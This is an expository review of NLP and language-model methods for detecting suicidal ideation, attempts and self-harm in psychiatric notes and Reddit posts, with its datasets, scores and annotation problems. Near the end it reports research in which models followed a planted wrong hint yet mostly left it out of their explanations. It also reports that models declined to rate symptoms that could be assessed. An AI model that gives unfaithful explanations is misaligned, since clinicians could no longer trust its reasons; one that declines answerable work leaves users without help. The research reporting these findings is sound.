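| "Denies any suicidal ideation." | Negation | The patient reports no ideation |
| "Admitted in 2016 with suicidal ideation." | Time | Past ideation; the present is unknown |
| "Mother had suicidal thoughts after the divorce." | Family history | Nothing about the patient's own thoughts |
| "Found unresponsive after an overdose." | Intent | An attempt or an accident |
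| "Suicidal ideation/attempts:" | Heading | Nothing, until the clinician fills it in |

The older approach to these cases uses hand-written rules. ConText, a widely used algorithm from 2009, looks for trigger words such as "denies" or "history of", determines how much of the sentence each one applies to, and marks any clinical term in that range as negated, historical or about someone else. This works well on formulaic sentences, but it fails on the overdose example in the table because no word in that sentence indicates the intent.

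Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, used a rule-based program to detect ideation only in sentences with some variant of the phrase "suicidal ideation". In 500 such passages from London psychiatric records, the program found 265 of the 302 that described real ideation and wrongly flagged 24 others, for a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88. The recall covers only passages that contain the phrase, so it excludes ideation described in other words, such as "wants to end it all".

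For suicide attempts, the same team trained a classifier on a longer list of terms. Headings and questionnaire items such as "Have you ever attempted suicide?" caused many false positives, and precision was only 0.67 in an early check of 100 passages. Filtering out such phrases raised precision to 0.83 in the final test, with a recall of 0.98. Some of the remaining errors involved passages that a human reader would also find difficult, such as one in which a patient said that she wanted to die but that her overdose was not a suicide attempt.

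Fernandes and colleagues built both tools to find patients who had ever had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt, so a mention of ideation in 2016 is a correct hit. It is an error only when the tools are used to find patients who are suicidal now.

### What neighboring sentences add

*Using Deep Neural Networks with Intra- and Inter-Sentence Context* (Song, Downs and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a sentence whose meaning depends on the next one. A boy says that he wants to jump out of the window. This is a suicidal thought if the next sentence is that he feels life is not worth continuing, but it may not be if the next sentence is that he wants to escape from his family.

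The team tested the idea on records of 499 adolescents with autism in south London. Annotators had marked explicit mentions of suicidality as positive, negative or uncertain, which gave 10,597 labeled sentences among about 338,000. The model used a recurrent and convolutional network, not a transformer, to process the target sentence, and a simpler encoder to summarize all the text before and after it. That encoder kept a running sum and multiplied the old total by 0.9 each time it added a sentence, so a sentence ten places further away counted about 0.35 times as much.

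The table gives the F1 scores (out of 100) with and without this context. The team used a fixed rule to combine the sentence labels for each patient.

| Label | Sentences, no context | Sentences, context | Patients, no context | Patients, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 77.1 | 78.3 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| Negative | 81.6 | 82.9 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| Uncertain | 53.1 | 53.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 |

Context helped in every row, but mostly by a point or two, and the standard deviations across the five test folds were mostly between 1 and 3 points. When Song and colleagues dropped the uncertain and unlabeled sentences and classified the rest as positive or negative, context made no difference at the sentence level (95.9 with it, 96.1 without, on positive sentences). This is probably because the annotators marked explicit mentions, most of which make sense on their own. Cases like the window example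 are a real problem, but this dataset probably contains few of them.

Learning from examples improved performance far more than using context did. On the same positive-or-negative task, a rule-based negation tool scored 73.1 on positive sentences, more than 20 points below either network.

The fixed rule for combining sentences labels a document positive if any sentence in it is positive, and a patient positive if any of their documents is positive. False positives accumulate quickly under this rule. The London documents average 69 sentences each. If a model wrongly flagged 1 percent of irrelevant sentences, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag half of all irrelevant documents of that length (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ = 0.50). The rule also doesn't account for when an episode occurred, so a single old episode makes the patient positive permanently.

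### A sentence model for depression notes

In *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia*, Vance, Way and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to classify sentences in the notes of patients with major depression at a network of community clinics in Texas. Mental health clinicians gave each sentence one or more of four labels: anhedonia (the inability to feel pleasure or interest), ideation without intent or plan, ideation with intent or plan, and none of these. The second label also covers sentences in which intent and plan are unknown, so it does not mean that the patient was asked about a plan and denied having one.

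Eight clinicians independently labeled 94 sentences, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was 0.47. All eight were licensed and used the standard diagnostic manual, so a shared profession does not guarantee close agreement. After discussing their disagreements and expanding the instructions, they labeled a different set of 78 sentences and reached 0.80. That score comes from a small sample, and two of the eight left before the main annotation began.

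The model was first trained on about 190,000 unlabeled clinical notes. The team then fine-tuned it on 2,198 labeled notes, used 1,247 for testing and adjustment, and kept 1,016 for validation.

| Label | Precision, validation | F1, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ideation with intent or plan | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ideation without intent or plan | 0.87 | 0.89 |

These high scores come from favorable conditions. Vance and colleagues used a keyword search to pick text with many relevant passages. This raises precision compared with ordinary notes and leaves out ideation that clinicians described in unexpected words. All the notes came from one provider. Holmusk, the company that owns the database, funded the study and employed the team.

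By design, the model also does not distinguish past from present. A sentence about ideation ten years ago gets the same label as one about this morning, and a sentence that mentions a past plan and present thoughts gets both ideation labels. The team argues that notes between intake and discharge mostly describe the patient's current state. That may be true of routine follow-up visits, but clinicians take the psychiatric history during intake evaluations.

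Vance and colleagues ran the model on the wider database of 39,034 patients with depression. The share with any information on suicidality rose from 71.4 percent in structured fields alone to 81.9 percent when the model's output was added. They compare the second figure with published rates of suicidal thoughts, which are much lower, and suggest that the database contains sicker patients. But under their method, the 81.9 percent includes patients for whom either the presence or the absence of symptoms could be established, so it isn't a rate of suicidal thoughts.

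### ScAN, a dataset of whole hospital stays

Training a model to judge a whole hospital stay requires labels for whole stays. Rawat and colleagues labeled 697 stays from MIMIC-III to create ScAN, which covers 12,759 notes, about 18 per stay, and contains 19,690 annotations of passages about suicide attempts or ideation. They chose stays with diagnosis codes for suicide or overdose, so nearly every patient was already under some suspicion of self-harm.

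For attempts, a stay or passage can be positive, negative (for instance, the self-harm was accidental), unsure or neutral (the text does not mention the subject). For ideation, it can be positive, negative (the notes rule ideation out) or neutral.

Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Labels*, re-examined 15,585 of the annotated passages and found that 14,048 were about attempts and only 1,537 about ideation. They report that one trained annotator worked through the notes, and that a physician independently reviewed 330 of them (2.6 percent) and made the final decision where the two disagreed.

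According to Mai and colleagues, the annotator first judged the stay as a whole and then labeled the matching sentences. The annotator could therefore use the psychiatrist's note from the next day to label "found after an overdose", as a clinician would when interpreting it. But near-identical sentences can then be labeled positive in one stay and unsure in another, and a model given only the sentence cannot tell them apart.

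### How ScANER works

Eighteen hospital notes together are far too long for a standard encoder, and most of the text is about blood pressure, ventilation and medication. ScANER, the model that Rawat and colleagues released with the dataset, therefore works in two stages. A retriever finds the relevant passages, and a predictor uses them to label the stay.

The retriever is a RoBERTa-type encoder. The software divides every note into paragraphs of 20 consecutive sentences, and neighboring paragraphs overlap by five sentences. On top of the encoder sit three small classification layers, one for each question about a paragraph:

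- Does it contain any evidence of suicidal behavior or ideation?
- Is it positive, negative or unsure, or neutral for a suicide attempt? (Negative and unsure share one class.)
- Is it positive, negative or neutral for ideation?

The training loss combines three cross-entropy losses, one for each layer, and all three update the same encoder. Training on the two detailed questions therefore also affects the summary vector that the retriever uses for the first question.

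The classes are extremely uneven, with only 928 of 40,013 paragraphs positive for ideation. To counter this, the team multiplied the loss on each paragraph by a weight that depends on how rare its label is:

weight = log(2.5 × N / N_label), with a minimum of 1

Here N is the number of paragraphs and N_label is the number with that label. For positive ideation, 2.5 × 40,013 / 928 is 107.8, and its natural logarithm is about 4.7. Neutral paragraphs make up nearly all the rest, so the formula gives them slightly less than 1 and their weight is raised to the minimum of 1. If the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the correct label, the unweighted loss is 3.0 for either kind of paragraph. Weighting raises the loss to 14.0 for a positive paragraph and leaves it at 3.0 for a neutral one.

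The logarithm makes this a fairly gentle correction. Positive paragraphs are 43 times rarer than average and get a weight of 4.7, so they carry roughly a tenth of the total weight despite being about 2 percent of the data. Weighting each label by its inverse frequency would have been a much stronger correction, and a few odd or mislabeled paragraphs could then have dominated training.

The weights also shift the model's output away from the real probability of ideation. In a simple choice between positive and neutral, a well-fitted model with these weights outputs 0.5 when the real probability is only 1 / (1 + 4.7), or 0.18. It will therefore flag many paragraphs that are probably neutral. This makes sense for a retriever, because the predictor can discard a false alarm but never receives a paragraph that the retriever missed. The retriever's recall on evidence paragraphs was 0.87 and its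 precision 0.79, which gives an F1 of 0.83.

In the second stage, the predictor turns each retrieved paragraph into a vector and applies attention across the paragraphs, using the same operation that relates words within a note. A clear psychiatric assessment can then receive more weight than a passing mention in a nursing note. The predictor combines the weighted vectors into one summary of the stay, which its final layers use to predict suicide attempts and ideation. During training, the team added irrelevant paragraphs to the predictor's input because the retriever would also supply some in use.

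### Results for attempts and ideation

ScANER classified hospital stays for suicide attempts with a macro F1 of 0.78. It distinguished overdoses from unrelated illnesses far better than it distinguished attempts from accidents. The F1 was 0.96 for neutral stays and 0.87 for positive ones, but only 0.52 for the combined class of negative and unsure stays.

On ideation the macro F1 was 0.60. The model labeled 83 stays positive:

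| Reference label for the stay | Stays | ScANER: positive ideation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 44 | 41 |
| Negative (ruled out) | 35 | 27 |
| Neutral (not mentioned) | All others | 15 |

Recall was high, at 0.93 (41 of 44). Precision was 0.49 (41 of 83), so about half of the positive labels were wrong.

The second row, the most informative, covers the 79 stays whose notes either confirm ideation or rule it out. ScANER flagged 68 of them, 41 correctly, for a precision of 0.60. Flagging all 79 would have given a precision of 0.56. The model had learned to detect discussion of suicidal thoughts, but very little about whether the patient was having them.

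Rawat and colleagues traced these errors to the model mistaking past ideation for present ideation. This mistake is easy to make with hospital notes because a patient with a long psychiatric history may have "history of suicidal ideation" copied into one note after another, while the statement that the patient has no such thoughts now appears only once. Attention over paragraphs can in principle give that one statement more weight, but a weighted sum does not by itself record which note came last or which period a sentence describes.

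The class weights are an unlikely cause. Passages that rule out ideation are even rarer in ScAN than passages that confirm it (554 versus 897, as counted by Garg and colleagues), so the formula should give them at least as much weight.

The labels may be part of the problem. Garg and colleagues searched around each annotated passage for words such as "previous" and "history of", and 27.8 percent of the passages labeled as present ideation had such a word nearby. They predict that a model trained on these labels will learn to associate mentions of the past with current ideation, which is the error ScANER makes, but they did not train a model to test this. Their keyword search also covered three-sentence windows, where "previous" may refer to a previous operation. ConText, which checks whether the word applies to the passage, found historical markers in 12.5 percent. That is still one passage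 in eight, though some of those labels may be correct, since a patient can have both past and current ideation.

Their count also shows that looking for denials misses some evidence against ideation. Of the passages labeled as absent ideation, 65 percent had a negating word nearby, and 13.5 percent had no sign of negation, past time or uncertainty that either method could detect. A statement like "feels safe and is looking forward to going home" can count against ideation without containing a negative word.

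Merging negative and unsure attempts also loses information. Uncertain wording appeared near 17.1 percent of the passages that the annotator marked as unsure, compared with 1.7 percent of those marked as intentional self-harm. Garg and colleagues object that the merged class treats a clinician's open question about an overdose as a finding that no attempt took place, and they recommend that teams at least report the results separately.

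### Later work on ScAN

In the first follow-up, *Parameter Efficient Transfer Learning for Suicide Attempt and Ideation Detection*, Rawat and Yu (2022) annotated 220 notes from the University of Pittsburgh and about 880 from the US Veterans Health Administration under the ScAN guidelines. They could not link notes from the same stay, so they tested only the retriever. The table gives macro F1 before and after they fine-tuned the whole model on half of the new notes.

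| Notes | Evidence, before | Evidence, after | Ideation, before | Ideation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Veterans | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Without retraining, the model found relevant paragraphs about as well as it had in Boston, although the team had selected notes that contained suicide-related phrases, which makes the task easier. The model was again worse at deciding whether ideation was present or absent.

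Differences in training data may explain why the two hospitals' results differed after fine-tuning. The veterans' training set had 440 paragraphs that ruled ideation out, because the agency regularly screens veterans with any suicidal behavior and clinicians record the negative answers. Pittsburgh's had 34, and Rawat and Yu attribute the drop in Pittsburgh to this imbalance. A model may need hundreds of labeled denials to separate them from positive cases, although the veterans' training set was also larger overall.

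Mai and colleagues achieved the best later result for attempts. Their system works on single sentences. One classifier discards those unrelated to suicide, and a second sorts the rest into positive, negative and unsure mentions of attempts and ideation. Both are recurrent networks, which did better on this task than T5, a transformer the team also tried.

Hand-written rules then account for negation and time, which the classifiers handle badly. The software searches the stay for a sentence that contains a phrase such as "suicide attempt" or "intentional overdose" and no word for the past ("previous", "history") or for denial ("deny", "unintentional"). If it finds one, it relabels all the positive and unsure sentences in the stay as positive; otherwise, it relabels them all as unsure. It also drops sentences about past attempts before it assigns the final label.

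The stay-level macro F1 for attempts was 0.93, compared with 0.78 for ScANER, and the F1 for the negative and unsure class was 0.83, compared with 0.52. Removing the relabeling rules lowered the macro F1 by about a third. However, the two systems were tested on different stays, and the newer test set was smaller, with only 18 negative or unsure stays. For that class, an F1 of 0.83 corresponds to about 15 stays found and 3 false alarms, so a change in two or three stays would shift the score noticeably.

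The system scored 0.92 with discharge summaries alone, almost the same as with all the notes. The physician who writes the summary has already reviewed the stay and resolved many of the contradictions in the notes. A hospital that wants an answer while the patient is still on the ward has no discharge summary, and the system scored 0.77 with nursing notes alone.

Mai and colleagues still predict only attempts, and they acknowledge that their method does not work well on vaguer statements such as suicidal ideation. Including the ideation sentences in the final step lowered the macro F1 for attempts by about 16 percent, so they left those sentences out. This also discarded useful evidence in one stay that the annotator had labeled negative. The notes included the statement "Patient not suicidal", but the classifier labeled it as ideation, so the system ignored it and classified the stay as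 unsure.

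## Generative models on psychiatric notes

The Houston encoders were trained for their task on 400 labeled notes at a time. A generative model, the kind behind ChatGPT, can attempt the same task from written instructions alone. It scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Because it has no classification layer, a team using it as a classifier has to set up the input so that the next few tokens form a label.

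### From an instruction to a label

The invented note from earlier reads, "Thoughts of ending his life most evenings. Overdosed in 2019, wanting to die. Denies cutting." A prompt for this note would define the labels (in the team's own words or those of a scale such as the C-SSRS), ask which apply, and specify the answer's format. Many teams ask for JSON, a plain-text format that other software can read. The correct reply might be {"ideation": 1, "attempt": 1, "exposure": 0, "self-injury": 0}.

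A program has to extract the labels from that reply, and a correct answer in the wrong format can be counted as an error. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, recommend checking every reply against the required format and flagging any that don't match. They also set the temperature to 0. Temperature is the number by which the software divides the token scores before the softmax. At 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token, so the same note should get the same answer each time. Small changes in the prompt's wording can alter how a model handles an ambiguous sentence, so they refine the prompt on one set of notes and measure its accuracy on another.

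Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, adds labeled examples to the prompt. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged but can help the model distinguish between similar categories. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o mini a shortened version of their coding manual and eight labeled examples. In a few trials without the examples, the model had not clearly separated suicidal language from signs of depression or anxiety. Text that teenagers type on their phones has little in common with a psychiatrist's prose, but classifying clinical notes requires the same distinction.

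Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. It uses prompts paired with correct replies and the same cross-entropy loss as for an encoder, calculated on the tokens of the reply. The team can also have the model write out its reasoning before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the final label can draw on the text before it. OpenAI trained its reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, to do this without being asked.

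### A list of labels or one question per label

The simplest prompt asks the model to list the labels that apply. But a softmax makes the possible next tokens compete for probability, so when the model is about to write "ideation", little probability is left for "attempt", even if both are true. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 models typically put nearly all the probability on one label at each step, and that larger and fine-tuned versions did so most strongly. On tweets labeled from a set of 11 emotions, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next label generated in 48 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model.

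A team can still use the finished list, but it cannot treat those probabilities as confidence scores or move a cut-off to catch more cases. The alternative is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label and compare the model's scores for the two answer tokens. With only two options, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of their difference:

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

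If "yes" scores 7.0 and "no" scores 5.0, the difference is 2.0 and the probability is 0.88, the same as for an encoder with a score of 2.0. Each label gets its own probability, so a team can choose a separate cut-off for each. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) used this method for 24 risk and protective factors in Reddit posts. The method requires access to the token scores and one pass through the model for every label.

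*Koa-decision* (2026) describes an option that uses less computation, which trains the model to spread the probability of a single token over all the labels that apply. One pass then covers every label, although the probabilities still add up to 1. Another compromise is a JSON reply with a 0 or 1 for every label. The model must output a value for each label, but it conditions later values on the earlier ones.

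Splitting the task into separate questions does not reliably improve accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. On posts labeled for emotion, the two methods had F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.39 for the generated list. On posts labeled for moral values, they scored 0.51 and 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the list. A fine-tuned BERT scored higher than all of them, with 0.64 on emotion and 0.82 on moral values.

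A team without access to token scores can ask the model for a graded answer. Saha and Edgcomb use a scale from −3 (strong evidence against) to +3 (strong evidence for), which lets them choose a cut-off afterwards.

### The Dresden study

Wiest, Verhees and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, tested three versions of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, on German psychiatric notes. One was the standard model with 70 billion parameters. Other developers had fine-tuned the other two, Sauerkraut and Emgerman, on German text. The test set was 100 randomly chosen admission notes from patients treated on an acute ward in Dresden in 2023. Two psychiatrists agreed on a reference label of suicidal or not suicidal for each patient. They counted suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts identified by the time of admission as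 suicidal.

The simplest prompt described the model's role and asked whether the patient was suicidal. Others added one, two or three fictitious examples with explanations. In the last variant, the model first answered with an explanation, then received that output in a second prompt that required a true or false reply.

| Model | Prompt | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
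| Standard | Question only | 85.1 | 63.0 | 74.1 |
| Sauerkraut | Question only | 87.5 | 61.2 | 74.4 |
| Emgerman | Question only | 42.6 | 89.8 | 66.2 |
| Emgerman | Three examples | 83.0 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Standard | Explanation first | 63.8 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| Sauerkraut | Explanation first | 81 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Emgerman | Explanation first | 17.0 | 75.5 | 46.3 |

(The article gives Emgerman's specificity in the third row as 98.8, but only 89.8 fits the mean it reports, so two digits have probably changed places.)

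The best combination, Emgerman with three examples, was right on 87.5 percent of notes. Examples helped the standard model much less, raising its mean from 74.1 to 80.3. The best prompt differed between models, so a hospital could not expect the winning prompt to work as well with a different model.

Asking for an explanation first made two of the three models worse. Emgerman fell below the 50 percent expected by chance, more likely because the two-step procedure failed than because the model could not interpret the notes. The second answer depended on the first explanation, so any vagueness or error in the explanation would carry over to the answer. This finding applies to a 2023 model prompted in a particular way and is weak evidence about later models trained to reason.

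The percentages for the best combination correspond to correctly identifying 39 of 47 suicidal patients and 45 of 49 others. That makes 96 notes, so four of the 100 are apparently missing, perhaps because the model gave no usable answer. With only 47 positive cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 70 to 91 percent. The team tried 15 combinations of model and prompt on the same notes and reported the best, which tends to overstate its performance. Testing it on a second set of notes would have shown by how much. The team did not test an encoder or a rule-based program on these notes.

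Wiest and colleagues write that for clinicians to rely on such a tool, its sensitivity should approach 100 percent, even if that means more false alarms. The model missed 8 of 47 suicidal patients, so its sensitivity was about 83 percent, far below that level. The researchers say about 80 percent may be adequate for assembling a research cohort.

### Running the model inside the hospital

The Dresden team ran Llama-2 on a hospital computer, so no notes left the hospital. The best-known generative models run on their vendors' servers, so using one normally means sending the whole note to an outside company. Psychiatric notes are especially sensitive because they describe suicide attempts, family conflicts and drug use in enough detail to identify someone even after the name is removed. Saha and Edgcomb point out that in the United States, records of treatment for substance use have federal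 protection beyond HIPAA, the ordinary health privacy law.

Running a model locally requires downloadable parameters and enough memory to hold them. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, usually with a small loss of accuracy. At four bits per parameter, the same model needs about 13.5 gigabytes. Local models can also be slow. Saha and Edgcomb's larger model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 25 minutes to score 200 synthetic notes. At that rate, a database of five million notes would take one machine more than a year.

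A "local" model can run on a cloud server. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ran on a Microsoft cloud server behind the firewall of an English health trust. The important legal factors are who controls the data and under what agreement. Some institutions accept a hosted model on those terms. The smartphone study used a HIPAA-compliant version of GPT-4o mini whose vendor could not train on the inputs.

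Running a model locally has two further advantages for research. A downloaded model stays the same until somebody replaces it, whereas a vendor can change or withdraw a hosted one. The team can also read the token scores directly. However, a hospital can run only models that are available for download and fit its hardware.

### GPT models on the Houston notes

The Houston team next tried generative models on its psychiatric evaluations. *Multi-Label Classification with Generative AI Models in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested GPT-4.5 with guided prompts. *Explainable Suicide Phenotyping from Initial Psychiatric Evaluation Notes* (Li, Wang, Shahani and colleagues, 2024) then tested GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The proceedings for the second paper are dated 2024, but the work is from 2025. The table also includes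 the best encoder for comparison.

| Model | Method | Year | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, multi-label | Fine-tuning | 2024 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning | 2025 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Best of 4o, o1 and o3-mini | Examples in the prompt | 2025 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy of 0.94 is a partial-match score, which gives credit for each correct label even if another label on the same note is wrong. For example, if a note's true labels are ideation and attempt, and the model adds self-injury, it has judged three of the four possible labels correctly and scores 0.75 by partial match. It scores 0 by exact match, which requires the whole set to be right.

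Partial-match and exact-match accuracy can differ widely. At a partial-match accuracy of 0.94, 100 notes with four labels each would contain 24 wrong decisions. If those errors fell independently, about 22 notes would have at least one (1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.22). Slides by Li for *Explainable Suicide Phenotyping from Initial Psychiatric Evaluation Notes* show a similar gap across the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the three newer models, with F1 between 0.88 and 0.90 under relaxed matching but only 0.70 to 0.79 under exact matching. The exact-match scores are more relevant for anyone who needs a complete and correct description of each patient.

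Huang and colleagues also scored each combination of labels as its own category. Four labels allow 16 combinations, from none to all four, and the rarest may occur in only a handful of notes. A model can have a high overall score while failing on most combinations. GPT-3.5 had the highest overall scores, but GPT-4.5 performed more evenly across combinations, including rare ones. This fits with GPT-3.5 having been fine-tuned and GPT-4.5 prompted, since fine-tuning gives a model few chances to learn a rare combination, whereas a prompt can define every label equally well.

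The models often confused ideation with attempts. Clinical language makes this easy, since a phrase like "overdosed, wanting to die" describes both an act and the thought behind it. The annotation rules determine whether such a phrase gets an ideation label as well as an attempt label, and a model has to learn those rules from the prompt or the training notes. The Houston rules were broad. Li's slides give "Recurrent thoughts of death" as an example of ideation, although a person can think about death without a wish to be dead, the lowest level of ideation on the Columbia scale.

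Huang and colleagues also describe cautious over-labeling, a tendency to add labels not in the reference. The extra labels raise recall but lower precision, and precision would fall much further in a general clinic, where few notes mention ideation.

### How large the gain over encoders is

The rise from 0.88 to 0.94 halves the error rate if partial match, like the encoder's accuracy, counts each label decision equally. Li's thesis *MINDFUL* (2025) presents the encoder and reasoning-model results as successive steps on the same collection of notes, whose annotators had agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95). An improvement this large is unlikely to be noise alone. But the encoder's scores are averages over 15 test sets that together covered all 500 notes, while a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 can be tested fairly only on notes left out of its training. The F1 scores are comparable only if they are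 all micro F1, as RoBERTa's was.

Kormilitzin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same training and test notes for both kinds of model. They used Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to find acts of self-harm and their timing in mental health notes from Oxford. Notes that recorded only suicidal thoughts counted as negative. They refined Gemma's prompt on 542 labeled notes, checked it on another 542, and tested it on 268 more. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa on the first 542 notes and another on all 1,084. The table gives F1 scores.

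| Label | RoBERTa, 542 notes | RoBERTa, 1,084 notes | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm present | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Within the last 90 days | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| More than 90 days ago | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Timing unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

Gemma's advantage was larger where RoBERTa had fewer examples, although 0.39 and 0.51 are poor scores. Doubling the training notes closed much of the gap in the first two rows. When the team asked only whether the note recorded self-harm in the last 90 days, a retrained RoBERTa scored 0.81 and Gemma 0.74. For a single, common label with a thousand annotated notes, the older and much smaller model was at least as good.

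How the team selected notes for annotation may favor Gemma. They used a smaller Gemma 3 model to flag notes that might mention self-harm, so any act described in a way that this model missed never reached the test set. The larger Gemma might well have missed some of those acts too.

The remaining errors resemble those of earlier systems. Gemma sometimes misread standard risk-assessment wording as a report of an actual act, and it missed brief mentions in long social histories. It also interpreted "a few weeks ago" as more than 90 days ago.

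*Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports a similarly small difference between two models on children's emergency notes. The models had to detect any suicidal thought, attempt or self-injury at the visit, which reviewers labeled with a modified version of C-CASA. Llama 3.3 scored each note from −3 to +3, and each visit was assigned its highest note score. This method reached an AUROC of 0.962 over 3,104 visits. A much smaller medical model, which turned each sentence into a vector and compared it with labeled sentences, reached 0.970. The smaller model required labels for individual phrases in 724 other visits, while the Llama method needed only note-level labels from those visits to develop the prompt.

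All of these models have newer successors, but the evidence on those comes mostly from other kinds of text. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated 100 symptoms and signs from transcripts of three simulated interviews. Both were right on 72 percent of items, better than most of the 108 early-career clinicians who rated the videos. Both also marked items as impossible to assess more often than clinicians did, even when the transcript contained enough information. This is a different kind of caution from the Houston models' over-labeling, which newer models may not share.

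### What a written justification can show

A generative model can explain its label in ordinary language, which an encoder cannot. Li and colleagues asked the three models to give a justification and evidence from the note along with each label. Li's slides include o3-mini's explanation for a patient who told staff they would next see him at his funeral but later denied suicidal thoughts. The explanation quotes the earlier statement and gives it more weight than the denial, reasoning that a psychiatrist can check in seconds.

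The slides repeat the same explanation word for word under non-suicidal self-injury, where it makes no sense because it mentions no injury. This may be a mistake in preparing the slides. If the model did produce it, the explanation was fluent and drew on real evidence but gave no reason for the label.

A model's explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. A persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, because the model can reach an answer for one reason and give a different, plausible one. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested the faithfulness of explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In one experiment, they added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, and the models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never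 mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

In another experiment, the team blanked out the part of the question that matched one step of the model's explanation and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10 percent of steps, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the stated steps often did not drive the answer. This result is weaker evidence than the hints, because an exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could still give the same answer with one missing. They also report that a removal was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

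*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones, on 150 questions of the same type. Redundant clues could also contribute to this result, since easy questions probably have more of them. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust an explanation just because the label is correct.

None of these experiments used psychiatric notes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies the study by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest existing test in medicine and recommends extending the method to free text.

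Requiring exact quotations prevents a model from inventing evidence, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the evidence it quotes. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* describes a system that can select evidence only from phrases in the post. The paper calls this "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness", because the model still reads the whole post when it assigns a risk level. A quotation lets a clinician judge whether the label is justified, which is often all the clinician needs. To test whether the model relied on the quoted sentence, a team could delete it from the note and run the model again. If the ideation label remains, something else must have supported it, either other text in the note or associations the model learned about psychiatric patients.

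## Columbia severity levels as training labels

A yes-or-no label for ideation, like the ICD code, does not record severity. Teams that want a model to grade severity need graded labels, and many take them from the Columbia scale. But when nobody has asked the patient the scale's questions, an annotator has to infer the answers from the text, and the model learns to reproduce the annotator's inferences.

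A study can avoid having readers label posts by giving people the scale itself. *Bored to Death* (2024) matched 228,052 Facebook posts to the C-SSRS answers of the 1,006 people who wrote them. Labels from these answers describe the person, even if the posts don't reflect what the person reported. Readers' labels describe the text instead, but they are much easier to collect because public posts are plentiful and researchers can rarely interview the people who wrote them.

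A model's score can improve because of its labels, training loss, network or data. Crediting an improvement to the Columbia scale requires comparing models that differ only in their labels. Most of the studies below compare models trained on the same labels, so their gains must have come from something else.

### Five labels for 500 Reddit users

Several later models use a dataset that Manas Gaur and co-workers built in 2019. They searched r/SuicideWatch and related forums for suicidal language, filtered out negated phrases, and found 2,181 users who seemed to have discussed or implied suicidal thoughts or acts. Four practicing psychiatrists labeled 500 of these users, with one label per user. The shares in the table come from Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur (2022), *A Risk-Averse Mechanism for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, and add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding.

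| Label | Share of users (%) | Counterpart in the Columbia scale |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 20 | None |
| Indicator | 20 | None |
| Ideation | 34 | All five ideation levels together |
| Behavior | 15 | The behavior section, apart from attempts |
| Attempt | 9 | One type of behavior |

The team added the first two labels because many people visit r/SuicideWatch to comfort someone else, whereas patients come to a clinic for themselves. *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who once battled suicidal tendencies and no longer knows where those tendencies went. The scale would count this as ideation, although the user wrote it to support another person. The Indicator label is for users who mention risk factors such as a divorce or a relative's suicide, usually out of sympathy,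 without any wish to harm themselves.

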